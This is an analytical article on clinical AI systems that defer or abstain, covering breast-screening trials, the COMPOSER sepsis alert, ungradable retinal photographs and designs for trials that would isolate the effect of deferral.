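| Recalls per 1,000, without and with AI | 38 → 37 | 48 → 55 | 19 → 21 |
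| Change in number of readings | None | −63.6% | −44.2% |

AITIC was the only one of these studies in which the AI settled any cases on its own. It classified nearly two-thirds of the mammograms as low risk and deferred the rest to two radiologists, who read them with AI support. In PRAIM, the AI gave no classification for about 40% of mammograms, but radiologists read every mammogram, classified or not. In MASAI, the AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists read it. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those with scores up to 9 and two read those with a 10. A mammogram with an obvious tumour therefore got two readers because its risk was high, even if the AI's assessment was not uncertain.

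PRAIM's comparison is the weakest of the three, because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used the AI software to read the mammograms it had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the group without AI. Before adjustment, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, a difference of about 8%. After Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the AI's tag and for which radiologists did the reading, the difference was 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate with AI, which had been higher than without it, was slightly lower after the adjustment.

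The adjustment is reasonable. When the researchers applied the same method to a placebo comparison, where no effect should appear, they found a difference of only 0.8%. But the uncertainty on that difference was about 11 percentage points in either direction, so the check couldn't rule out a moderate bias.

### Where the extra cancers came from

In all three studies, radiologists with AI found between 1.0 and 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, whether two, one or no radiologists read the low-risk mammograms. This suggests that the extra detections came mainly from the AI marking suspicious areas, which it did in all three studies, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove this.

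PRAIM provides more direct evidence. If a radiologist called a mammogram normal that the software rated highly suspicious, a warning marked the area and prompted a second look. Eisemann and colleagues call this the safety net. It appeared for 2,233 women. Radiologists changed their minds about 1,077 of them and eventually recalled 541, of whom 204 had cancer. That is about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, most of the overall gain of 1.0. The paper counts all 204 as cancers that radiologists would otherwise have missed, which may be too high because the other reader could have noticed some of them. Even so, 38% of these recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 15% of all recalls, so the warnings were useful.

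The safety net operates where the AI is confident, so finding these cancers is not a benefit of deferral. Deferral might have helped indirectly by giving radiologists more time for difficult mammograms. When they used the AI software, they typically spent 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged as normal and 30 seconds on one without a tag. But the researchers couldn't measure reading times without the AI, so they don't know whether radiologists spent longer on difficult mammograms than before.

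In AITIC, only mammograms that radiologists read could lead to a recall or a diagnosis, so the extra cancers must have come from the third or so that they read with the AI's help. The most obvious explanation is that the AI's marks on the images helped radiologists find them. Deferral may also have helped, because the radiologists had fewer mammograms to read and knew that the AI had not cleared any of these women, which may have made them more suspicious. The trial can't separate these effects from the effect of the marks.

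The results differed between two kinds of image, which offers a partial clue. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, published by the AI's manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, reports that about 17,300 of the women had ordinary digital mammograms and the other 14,000 had tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a layered picture. With ordinary mammograms, radiologists using the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 13 more women per 1,000. These increases account for nearly all of the extra cancers and recalls in the trial. With tomosynthesis, both rates stayed about the same and the reading workload fell by 65.5%.

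The tomosynthesis result is consistent with leaving low-risk images unread having saved labour and had little other effect. Alternatively, the AI's marks may have helped readers find some extra cancers while a similar number went undetected in the unread images.

Marks on the image may not help everywhere, either. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that Ambinder and colleagues found no significant benefit from AI assistance in the United States, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. A hospital that copies one of the European arrangements can't assume it will get the same increase in detection.

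### Leaving low-risk mammograms unread

The radiologists in PRAIM read every mammogram that the AI had tagged as normal, so the study shows what they would have missed by skipping them. After reading the 154,891 such mammograms in the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women, 20 of whom had cancer. Skipping these mammograms would have prevented about 94 false alarms for each cancer missed.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how many false alarms a missed cancer counts for. If it counts for ten, as in the survey by Dennison and colleagues, leaving the mammograms unread does less harm than reading them. If it counts for 1,250, which the median professional accepted in the bowel-scan study by Boone and colleagues, leaving them unread does far more harm. The figure of 1,250 may not carry over to breast screening, but every false alarm in the bowel-scan study meant a colonoscopy, while most of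 the false alarms here were milder, since only 82 of the 1,905 women had a biopsy.

Reading the tagged mammograms also takes time. If two radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds each on every one, as in the AI software, they spent about 3,400 hours in total, or about 170 hours for each cancer. In a programme short of radiologists, they might find more cancers by spending that time elsewhere.

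Vendors will probably quote such a system's negative predictive value, the share of cleared women who don't have cancer. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports on a study in which an AI classified 58% of ordinary mammograms and 68% of tomosynthesis examinations as low risk, with a negative predictive value of at least 99.8%. However, if 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, even an AI that cleared women at random would have a negative predictive value of 99.4%, so buyers should ask what share of all cancers was among the women the AI cleared.

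Eisemann and colleagues also simulated what would happen if nobody read the tagged mammograms. Compared with double reading without AI, recalls fell by 15.0%, and the number of cancers found was still 16.7% higher. In AITIC, which used a similar arrangement, recalls rose by 14.8%.

The two studies used different AI systems in different countries, and the way they presented the AI's findings may explain some of the contrast. In PRAIM, the safety net appeared only after a radiologist had called the mammogram normal, which reduces the risk of automation bias. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms as they had when the normal ones were mixed in. Radiologists who know that the AI has removed the easy cases may recall patients more readily. That would be the opposite of the reaction in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, where clinicians treated fewer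 of the patients who needed treatment when the AI deferred.

The AITIC researchers tested whether the AI strategy was noninferior, meaning no worse than double reading by more than a set margin. The strategy failed this test for recalls, which rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. Some coverage wrongly reports that this increase achieved noninferiority, including Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

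The AI strategy failed the test, but it may not have done more harm overall. It found about 30 more cancers among the 31,301 women and recalled about 220 more women, or roughly six extra false alarms per extra cancer. Many patients would accept that if finding those cancers early helped the women who had them.

### Cancers that came to light later

A higher detection rate can mean that screening finds dangerous cancers sooner, or that it finds cancers that would never have caused trouble (overdiagnosis). Overdiagnosis is a particular concern in PRAIM because about 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never spread. The 2025 paper has no figures for interval cancers, which Eisemann and colleagues planned to examine after two to three years.

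The MASAI trial found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI could have reduced interval cancers by as much as 35% or increased them by as much as 18%. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial narrowly met its target for noninferiority.

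News reports have overstated this. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), for example, says that AI reduced diagnoses in the following years by 12%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, correctly describes the reduction as not statistically significant. The interval cancers in the AI group were less often invasive, large or of an aggressive type. That is encouraging, but each group had fewer than a hundred interval cancers, and Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons only as descriptive.

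The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, is statistically significant but harder to interpret, because it counts only the cancers known so far:

| | Found at screening | Interval cancers | Total | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 338 | 82 | 420 | 80.5% |
| Without AI | 262 | 93 | 355 | 73.8% |

Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group, but screening with AI found 76 more cancers, and there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Apart from chance, the control group must also have had the other 65 cancers, still undetected at the end of follow-up. If none of the 65 would ever have caused harm, they shouldn't count, and the sensitivity with AI is about 77%, a gain of only 3 percentage points. If all of them would have become dangerous later, the control group's sensitivity was really about 62%, and the gain is 18 points.

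The additional cancers probably include both some that AI found early and some that would never have caused harm. Of the 76 additional cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive grade of in situ cancer. Both findings count against the view that AI mostly added harmless cancers. The next screening round should provide more evidence, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group if AI found them early. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the three MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

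MASAI is strong evidence that one radiologist with AI can safely replace two for most women, at least in a Swedish programme with experienced radiologists. It is much weaker evidence that mammograms can safely go unread, because a radiologist looked at every one and could still notice a cancer that the AI had scored as low risk. In AITIC, the radiologists doing standard double reading could notice such cancers during the trial, but a hospital that adopted the AI strategy alone would lose that safeguard.

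### The comparison that is missing

None of the three studies had a group in which radiologists used the same AI without deferral. Each compared double reading without AI to a package in which the AI sorted mammograms by risk and marked the images to help radiologists find cancers. Comparing that package with two radiologists reading every mammogram with the same marks would show what the sorting contributed. Sorting might well miss a few cancers while the marks help find many more, in which case a hospital with enough radiologists would do better to use the marks alone.

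Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team is running the same AI on the control group's mammograms. This could recover some of this information by letting them compare the two groups separately for low-risk and high-risk women. If most of the extra cancers were in low-risk women, the marks would be the likely cause, because those women had one reader instead of two. Among high-risk women, who had two readers in both groups, the comparison would not separate the effect of the marks from the effect of knowing the AI's score.

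A larger trial now under way in Britain will involve 700,000 women at 30 sites and test whether AI can replace the second reader (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). It should produce much firmer figures on interval cancers, but it does not test whether AI should abstain on some cases.

Other researchers have used AI to decide who needs another test. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a trial in women whose mammograms looked normal but whom an AI rated as high risk. The rate of what the researchers call "early detection failure" was more than five times lower in those who had an MRI scan. Ordering the scan resembles asking for a missing fact, and the benefit looks large. The result shows that MRI helps the women the AI picked. To show that the AI picked well, researchers would also need to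 compare this benefit with that of giving the same number of scans to women chosen by a simpler rule, such as breast density.

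## Evidence from sepsis alerts and retinal screening

In the breast-screening studies, radiologists were already available to read the cases the AI didn't decide. Many other systems have no such reader. When a sepsis alert can't assess a patient, no alarm appears. When a retinal screening system can't read a photograph, the patient usually has to see a specialist somewhere else.

### How COMPOSER recognises an unfamiliar patient

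Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. Early antibiotics save lives, but the first signs resemble those of many other illnesses, so some hospitals run software that watches patients' records and warns staff. COMPOSER, developed at the University of California San Diego, estimates a patient's risk every hour from vital signs, blood tests and other data. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe a check that comes before each estimate. It uses conformal prediction to test the patient's data instead of listing diagnoses:

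1. COMPOSER condenses the record into a short list of numbers.
2. It compares these with two stored sets of past examples, one with sepsis and one without, and measures how unusual the patient would be in each set.
3. It works out what share of each set is at least as unusual as the patient. If the share is above 5% in either set, COMPOSER calculates a risk score. Otherwise it reports "indeterminate".

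Suppose each set contains 1,000 examples. If 30 of the septic examples and 80 of the others are at least as unusual as the new patient, the shares are 3% and 8%, and the patient gets a score. If only 40 of the others were that unusual, the result would be indeterminate.

The researchers filtered the stored sets by how much data was missing and how badly the model had misjudged each example, and they chose the cutoffs to favour finding sepsis over avoiding false alarms. The sets are therefore not a fair sample of past patients, and an indeterminate result can mean that half the blood tests are missing or that the patient is unusual.

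The evaluation of COMPOSER used records from intensive care units and emergency departments in two hospital systems. In intensive care, 25% to 28% of the hourly checks on patients without sepsis were indeterminate, compared with 12% to 14% of the checks that counted as septic. In emergency departments, the figures were 14% to 16% for patients without sepsis and 7% to 10% for septic checks. COMPOSER tries again an hour later, so a single indeterminate result does not mean a missed case. In a typical group, only 1.1% of septic patients had an indeterminate result at every septic check. For the rest, indeterminate results can delay the warning, and a delay of hours can matter in sepsis.

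### The effect on false alarms

In intensive care at the second hospital, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for a plain neural network with the same inputs. In a 20-bed unit, that is a little under one false alarm an hour instead of about six. In the same hospital's emergency departments, false alarms fell by 78%.

Shashikumar and colleagues credit the indeterminate label with this reduction, but they didn't test COMPOSER with the check switched off. COMPOSER also differs from the plain network in other ways, such as giving less weight to old measurements. The check seems unlikely to account for the whole effect. In the intensive care comparison, the plain network wrongly flagged 33% of the non-septic hours and COMPOSER 9.3%, a difference of nearly 24 percentage points. The check withheld judgment on only about 25% to 28% of those hours, so to explain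 the whole difference, nearly all of the hours it withheld judgment on would have to be ones the plain network wrongly flagged.

The 85% fall in false alarms is also hard to reconcile with the share of alarms that were correct, which was almost the same for both systems, at 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the plain network. Together, these figures imply that correct alarms fell by about 84% too, unless the researchers calculated the two measures on different bases. A buyer should ask how many correct alarms a system loses as well as how many false ones it avoids.

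### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied what happened when two San Diego emergency departments switched on COMPOSER in December 2022 (*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*). If a patient's score was above a threshold, an alert appeared when a nurse opened the chart. The departments had about 235 alerts a month, and nurses answered just over half of them by choosing "Will notify MD immediately".

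The study covers 6,217 patients with sepsis, 5,065 in the 705 days before the alert launched and 1,152 in the 145 days after. It uses the earlier period to forecast what would have happened without the alert, allowing for season, patients' age and illness, COVID-19 and other factors.

| Outcome | Before | Forecast without the alert (95% interval) | Observed with the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% (9.8% to 13.0%) | 9.5% |
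| Received the full sepsis bundle | 48.3% | 48.4% (45.5% to 51.0%) | 53.4% |
| Antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% (81.3% to 84.4%) | 84.6% |
| Fluids on time | 54.2% | 53.9% (48.9% to 58.8%) | 59.3% |
| Moved to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% (30.7% to 34.2%) | 31.8% |

Mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than forecast (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), which amounts to 22 more survivors. Use of the full bundle, a set of tests and treatments that includes blood cultures, antibiotics and fluids, was 5.0 points higher than forecast (2.4 to 8.0).

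The improvement in treatment is fairly convincing, since the departments' use of the bundle had been steady and then rose at both sites. The fall in mortality is less certain. Observed mortality fell by only 0.8 points, from 10.3% to 9.5%, which could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. The other 1.1 points of the estimated reduction come from a forecast that mortality would have risen. That forecast is reasonable, because the alert ran from December to April and sepsis is deadlier in winter. But the earlier data included only one full December-to-April period, which was during the pandemic. Mortality also fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

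The number of patients diagnosed with sepsis rose from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day, while deaths among them stayed at about 0.75 a day. Winter may have brought more patients, or the alert may have led doctors to test and treat milder infections, which would then count as sepsis and lower the death rate without saving anyone. Patients' severity scores at diagnosis were similar in both periods, which counts against the second explanation but doesn't rule it out.

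The benefit is also surprisingly large. Compared with the forecast, about 58 more patients received the full bundle and about 21 more received antibiotics on time. For these to account for 22 extra survivors, more than one in three of the additional bundles would have had to save a life. Faster treatment within the time limits could also have helped, but some of the fall in deaths probably had another cause.

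Boussina and colleagues suggest that nurses' calls to doctors led to earlier antibiotics. When a nurse chose to notify a doctor, the patient got antibiotics about 20 hours sooner than when a nurse closed the alert without a response. But patients whose nurse chose "No infection suspected" also got them about 13 hours sooner, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Dismissing an alert is unlikely to have sped up treatment, so much of the pattern probably reflects differences between the patients in each group.

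### Why abstention can't take the credit

The study couldn't show that abstaining helped, even if the alert caused the entire fall in mortality, because it didn't test the alert without the check. Hospitals had no COMPOSER alert before December 2022, and afterwards they had one with the check built in, along with staff training and more attention to sepsis. An alert without the check might have saved fewer lives if extra false alarms had taught nurses to ignore it, or more if the check suppressed some useful warnings.

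Other evidence suggests that sepsis alerts can work without abstaining. Boussina and colleagues describe a 2017 randomised trial of 142 patients in which a machine-learning alert reduced deaths in hospital. That alert presumably had no built-in check for unfamiliar patients, because Shashikumar and colleagues wrote four years later that no existing sepsis model had one. The trial was small, but it is a reason not to assume that the check was responsible for the result in San Diego.

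The study also leaves out the patients whom abstention affects most directly. An indeterminate patient triggers no alert, so the nurse sees the same screen as for a low-risk patient. Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it is "not readily obvious" how staff should treat the two differently. They suggest grouping indeterminate patients by risk score and amount of missing data, and giving staff advice such as ordering more blood tests. Staff would then at least know that the patient still needs an assessment.

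*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of COMPOSER that gathers more information when its prediction is uncertain. If the risk score is between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of illnesses that mimic it, and the alert appears only if the notes support sepsis. Scores above 0.75 trigger an alert as before.

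On 754 emergency visits in May and June 2024, this cut false alarms by about 75%, from 0.034 to 0.0086 per patient per hour. Sensitivity was 70.8% with and without the notes. This is much better evidence for the effect of a single component than the 2021 comparison, because both versions use the same underlying model. Only 139 of the visits involved sepsis, so the true sensitivities could differ by several percentage points. The study measured accuracy but not patients' outcomes.

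No randomised trial of COMPOSER seems to have been published. A 2025 multicentre study, *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, used COMPOSER's scores to sort patients into those with probable and possible sepsis, but did not test the alert.

### Ungradable photographs

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye, and this damage can cause blindness if it is not treated in time. Screening programmes therefore photograph the retinas of people with diabetes. A photograph is ungradable if it is too poor to judge, for example because it is blurred or dark, or because the pupil was too small or a cataract clouded the view.

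Primary-care clinics can use IDx-DR without an eye specialist. One algorithm checks the photographs for focus, colour, exposure and whether the right part of the retina is in view, and another makes the diagnosis. If the photographs fail the check, IDx-DR gives no diagnosis.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested it at ten US primary-care sites. The trial led the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise IDx-DR, the first AI in any field of medicine that it allowed to diagnose without a clinician reading the image. Of the 852 people with a reliable reference diagnosis, the results were:

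| IDx-DR's result | More than mild disease | No or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 173 | 65 |
| Negative | 25 | 556 |
| Ungradable | 10 | 23 |

The published sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7% leave out the bottom row and include some statistical adjustments. The raw counts give three different answers:

| Treatment of the 33 ungradable patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
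| Leave them out | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| Count them as errors | 83.2% | 86.3% |
| Count them as referrals to a specialist | 88.0% | 86.3% |

The researchers had discussed their sensitivity target of 85% with the FDA in advance. IDx-DR would have missed that target under the intention-to-diagnose rule used in the second row. The third row better describes a clinic that refers patients whose images can't be graded, provided those patients attend the referral appointment.

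Another 40 people had no complete reference diagnosis. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a sensitivity of 80.7% and a specificity of 89.8% when they assumed that IDx-DR was wrong about all 40. Missing reference diagnoses could therefore have affected sensitivity more than ungradable photographs did.

### The same system without retakes or eye drops

Only 4% of patients in the trial were ungradable, but this required at least one retake for about a third of patients and pupil-widening drops for 24%.

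Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, used the system on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. Staff didn't use pupil-dilating drops, and they weren't allowed to retake photographs that IDx-DR had rejected. IDx-DR rejected the photographs of 26.1% of patients, and staff couldn't obtain a full set for another 10.5%. Therefore, 63% of patients got a result, compared with 96% in the American trial. IDx-DR's four-level grade matched the specialist's eye examination for 54% of the patients who got a result, or 34% of all those examined.

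The patients without a result were not a random sample. Those whose photographs IDx-DR rejected had a mean age of 61, compared with 46 for those it could grade. Among patients with severe disease in the left eye, 37% had no usable set of photographs to submit. If a programme left these patients out of its figures, it would exclude many of those who most needed screening.

On a medical student's first day with the camera, IDx-DR rejected 47% of the student's patients as ungradable. By the fourth day it rejected none, but after a break of more than six months the rate was 19%. The number of patients each day was small, but these results suggest that a hospital could reduce its ungradable rate by training staff before it pays for better software.

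Sending the rejected photographs to specialists would have helped less, because ophthalmologists could grade only about one in six of the sets that IDx-DR had rejected.

Ungradable rates are hard to compare across studies because researchers calculate them differently. In *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI* (2025), a Norwegian pilot, the product EyeArt reported both eyes as ungradable if either one was. The researchers got around this by uploading the gradable eye's photographs twice. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026), the researchers counted a photograph as ungradable if the two people judging it disagreed.

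### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Ungradable results can disrupt a busy clinic, even though they are a minor statistical problem in a trial with 33 such patients. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that were trying out Google's retinal AI. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses had been sending photographs to a specialist and waiting up to ten weeks for an answer, while the AI could in principle give one in ten minutes.

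*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the AI rejected more than a fifth of the images taken by nurses, who were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Clinics told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or couldn't take time off work. Nurses sometimes believed that a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and they lost time trying to retake or edit it. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) gives a range of 8% to 39% for the share of images rejected.

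During the study, the researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images together with the patient's medical records, and patients no longer automatically had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). Beede reports that this helped avoid unnecessary journeys, missed work and anxiety. The specialist review may have worked better than the German results would suggest because the specialists had the records too, or because the AI was rejecting more images that a person could read.

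People noticed the problem because each rejected photograph created a task for someone, and nurses and patients complained. An indeterminate sepsis result creates no task, so a hospital could have thousands of them without a complaint. It would discover a problem only by counting them and checking what happened to those patients. However, COMPOSER automatically reassesses a patient with an indeterminate result every hour, whereas a person whose photograph is rejected usually gets no further assessment unless she travels for one.

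A later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, included 7,651 patients, and specialists checked every image as a safeguard. It reports that 31.5% of patients needed a referral, but this figure combines referrals for retinal disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight. A clinic planning its specialist appointments would need a separate figure for each, since some patients with ungradable images may need only another photograph.

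### How many patients reach an eye clinic

A referral helps only if the patient attends the appointment. In ACCESS, a randomised trial in young people with diabetes, 25 participants were told during a diabetes appointment that an AI had found signs of eye disease. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* reports that 16 of them (64%, 95% confidence interval 43% to 81%) saw an eye-care provider within six months.

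The trial compares this with 22% in the control group, and a 2026 review, *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, presents both figures as attendance among participants with abnormal results. But the 22% covers everyone in the control group, who had a referral for a routine examination and had not been told that they had signs of disease. People who have just learned that they have signs of disease have a stronger reason to go, so the gap of 42 percentage points is weak evidence on whether AI makes patients more likely to follow up the same result.

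A trial in Rwanda made a fairer comparison. According to the same review, 51.5% of patients attended after a referral when they got an AI-supported result immediately, compared with 39.6% when they had to wait for a human to grade the images. Nearly half of the patients who got immediate results still didn't attend.

When only 64% of referred patients attend, the missed visits matter far more than how a study classifies ungradable patients. In the American trial of IDx-DR, 183 of the 208 people with disease had either a positive or an ungradable result. If a clinic referred all 183 and 64% attended, specialists would examine about 117 of the 208, or 56%. Counting ungradable patients as referrals instead of errors raises sensitivity by only 5 points.

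Even 56% could be too high, because the 64% comes from young people who had been told by the AI that they had signs of disease. Someone who hears only that the photograph didn't work may feel less urgency, and the patients with ungradable images at the German hospital were older and often had poorer sight, which can make travel harder. In a pilot study in northern India, *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2025), people with ungradable images and people with disease were both advised to visit a district hospital, then telephoned a month later and asked whether they had gone.

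*Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* describes the design of a larger randomised trial, with 2,364 participants. One group gets an AI result and counselling on the spot, and the other gets results by phone, usually two to four weeks later. The trial's main outcome is the share of people with confirmed disease requiring referral who attend the eye clinic, so referring more healthy people can't improve the result.

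## Designing a trial that isolates the effect of deferral

The San Diego hospitals switched on COMPOSER with its check for unfamiliar patients already built in, and the AITIC and MASAI trials each compared several changes at once with double reading. None of these studies can show how much deferral itself helped. To measure that, researchers have to compare an AI that defers with the same AI when it gives an answer for every patient.

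### Which groups to compare

A trial assigns patients to groups, called arms, and each arm gets a different strategy. Four arms are useful for studying deferral. The table gives invented results for 10,000 patients in each arm. In this example, the AI is more accurate than clinicians, and its answer is final unless it defers.

| Arm | AI errors | Clinician errors | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
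| Usual care, without AI | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| AI answers everyone | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| AI defers 2,000 patients by its own rule | 350 | 200 | 550 |
| AI defers 2,000 patients at random | 400 | 160 | 560 |

The hospital would have 50 fewer errors if it switched deferral off, because clinicians make 200 errors on the deferred patients and the AI would have made 150. A trial that compared only the deferring AI with usual care would not reveal this. It would show 250 fewer errors with the AI, so the vendor could truthfully say that the product works, and many readers would assume that deferral was part of the reason.

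The random-deferral control helps explain this. The AI's deferral rule leads to only 10 fewer errors than deferring patients at random. The rule does pick patients on whom the AI errs more often than usual (7.5% instead of 5%), but clinicians also err more often on those patients (10% instead of 8%).

Few trials have the resources to run all four arms. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs the usual-care arm. One that already uses the AI and is considering adding deferral needs only the arms with and without deferral. The random-deferral control matters mostly to developers, who can usually run it on stored data first. If they include it in a live trial, clinicians in both deferral arms should see the same message, and it has to be true in both. The message could be "No AI result for this patient", but not "The AI is unsure about this patient", which would be false for most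 of the randomly deferred cases.

### Designs that leave patients' care unchanged

Researchers can learn a good deal before any patient's care depends on the AI. In silent running, the AI assesses live patients but the people treating them don't see its output:

1. The developer freezes the software version and the deferral threshold.
2. For each patient, the software stores its answer, its confidence and whether it would have deferred.
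3. Clinicians treat the patient as usual.
4. Researchers establish the true diagnosis by the same method for everyone, whatever the clinician or the AI concluded.
5. Among the patients the AI would have deferred, they compare the clinicians' errors with the AI's.

The fourth step is the hardest, because a doctor who thinks a patient is healthy seldom orders the test that would prove otherwise.

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison on stored data in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*. On a set of chest X-rays, deferring 20% of cases raised accuracy on those cases by about 21 percentage points. The gain was about 26 points among men, but smaller and not statistically significant among women. The data don't establish the paper's conclusion that deferral benefits men but not women, because a real benefit can miss significance in a small sample. Still,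 a hospital should check for such differences among its own patients.

Silent running also exposes missing data and supplies the deferral and error rates that researchers need to plan a larger trial. However, clinicians never see the deferrals, so researchers can't learn how clinicians would respond to them. *Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, a position paper, warns that many health AI systems with strong retrospective accuracy have failed in practice. Good results from silent running, too, can justify starting a trial but shouldn't replace one.

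Researchers can also run the AI silently in one arm of a live study. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, did this when it gave half its clinicians a tool called AI Consult, which warns them about possible mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that the tool kept running for the other half and stored warnings that nobody saw, which gave Penda a baseline for comparison. In the first month, visits ended with a serious warning unresolved almost as often when clinicians could see the warnings as when they couldn't. Penda concluded that clinicians were often not acting on good advice, and began coaching them.

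In a reader study, clinicians judge stored cases while researchers vary what the AI shows them. This is the quickest way to compare several wordings of a deferral message, and researchers can include plenty of difficult cases. For each case, they should randomly choose which readers see the AI's answer and which don't. They should also withhold the answers that the AI's own rule would withhold, whether those answers are right or wrong. But a reader study can't measure the harm from delay, because no patient is waiting for treatment.

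A more realistic option is to try both strategies on each patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) did this for AI advice at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined the patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician examined the same patient separately and provided all the treatment, so the AI's advice couldn't harm anyone. The physician later judged both plans without knowing which was which.

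A trial can test decisions with and without deferral on the same patient. The clinician first sees the deferral message and records a decision. The software then reveals the withheld answer and lets the clinician change the decision. Because each patient supplies both results, the trial needs only about half as many patients as one with two separate arms. But the fixed order probably makes the trial understate the harm that deferral prevents, because a clinician who has already committed to a plan may resist a wrong answer that would have misled her if she had seen it first. The trial also can't compare patients' outcomes with and without deferral, since each patient gets only one treatment.

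### Randomising clinicians or clinics

Deferral can change patients' outcomes only if it changes their care. One way to allow for this is to randomly assign each clinician to work with deferral on or off for the whole trial. The results then include effects that take weeks to develop, such as clinicians' growing trust in the answers the AI does give.

Clinicians who work together can make the two arms more alike. They discuss cases and take over each other's patients, and a deferred case may go to a specialist who serves both arms. If deferral lengthens that specialist's queue, patients in the other arm wait longer too, and the trial underestimates the harm from deferral. Randomising whole clinics mostly avoids this. But a network with 16 clinics then has only eight in each arm, and one unusual clinic can distort the result.

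Clinics can also switch over in stages, in a stepped-wedge design. All the clinics start with an AI that gives an answer for every patient. Every month or two, a randomly chosen group of clinics switches to an AI that defers, until all have switched. This suits a hospital group that intends to introduce deferral everywhere but can't train all its staff at once. If the clinics start with no AI instead, the trial measures the effect of the whole product rather than deferral alone.

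Because more clinics use deferral as the trial goes on, its effect can be confused with other changes over time. If the trial starts in winter and ends in summer, patients may do better at the end because fewer of them have flu. The analysis therefore has to compare clinics that have switched with clinics that haven't in the same month. In San Diego, both emergency departments switched on COMPOSER in the same month, so Boussina and colleagues had to compare outcomes with a forecast of what would have happened without it.

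Since deferral is usually a software setting, clinics could also turn it on and off in randomly chosen weeks. This would make it much easier to separate the effect of deferral from seasonal effects, though clinicians may carry habits over from one week to the next.

### Randomising at the moment of deferral

The most direct test leaves the AI alone until it is about to defer, then draws lots:

1. The AI assesses the patient and its rule says to defer.
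2. The software checks for signs of an emergency. If it finds any, it alerts the clinician and leaves the patient out of the draw.
3. Otherwise it picks one of three actions at random: show the answer, withhold it with a notice, or withhold it silently.
4. The clinician decides, and researchers follow the patient.

The effect of deferring is the difference in outcomes between patients whose clinicians saw the AI's answer and patients whose clinicians got a notice that it had deferred. The effect of the notice itself is the difference between patients whose clinicians got it and patients whose clinicians got no message. If clinicians miss more treatments with the notice than without it, the hospital should reword the notice before concluding that the AI defers on the wrong cases.

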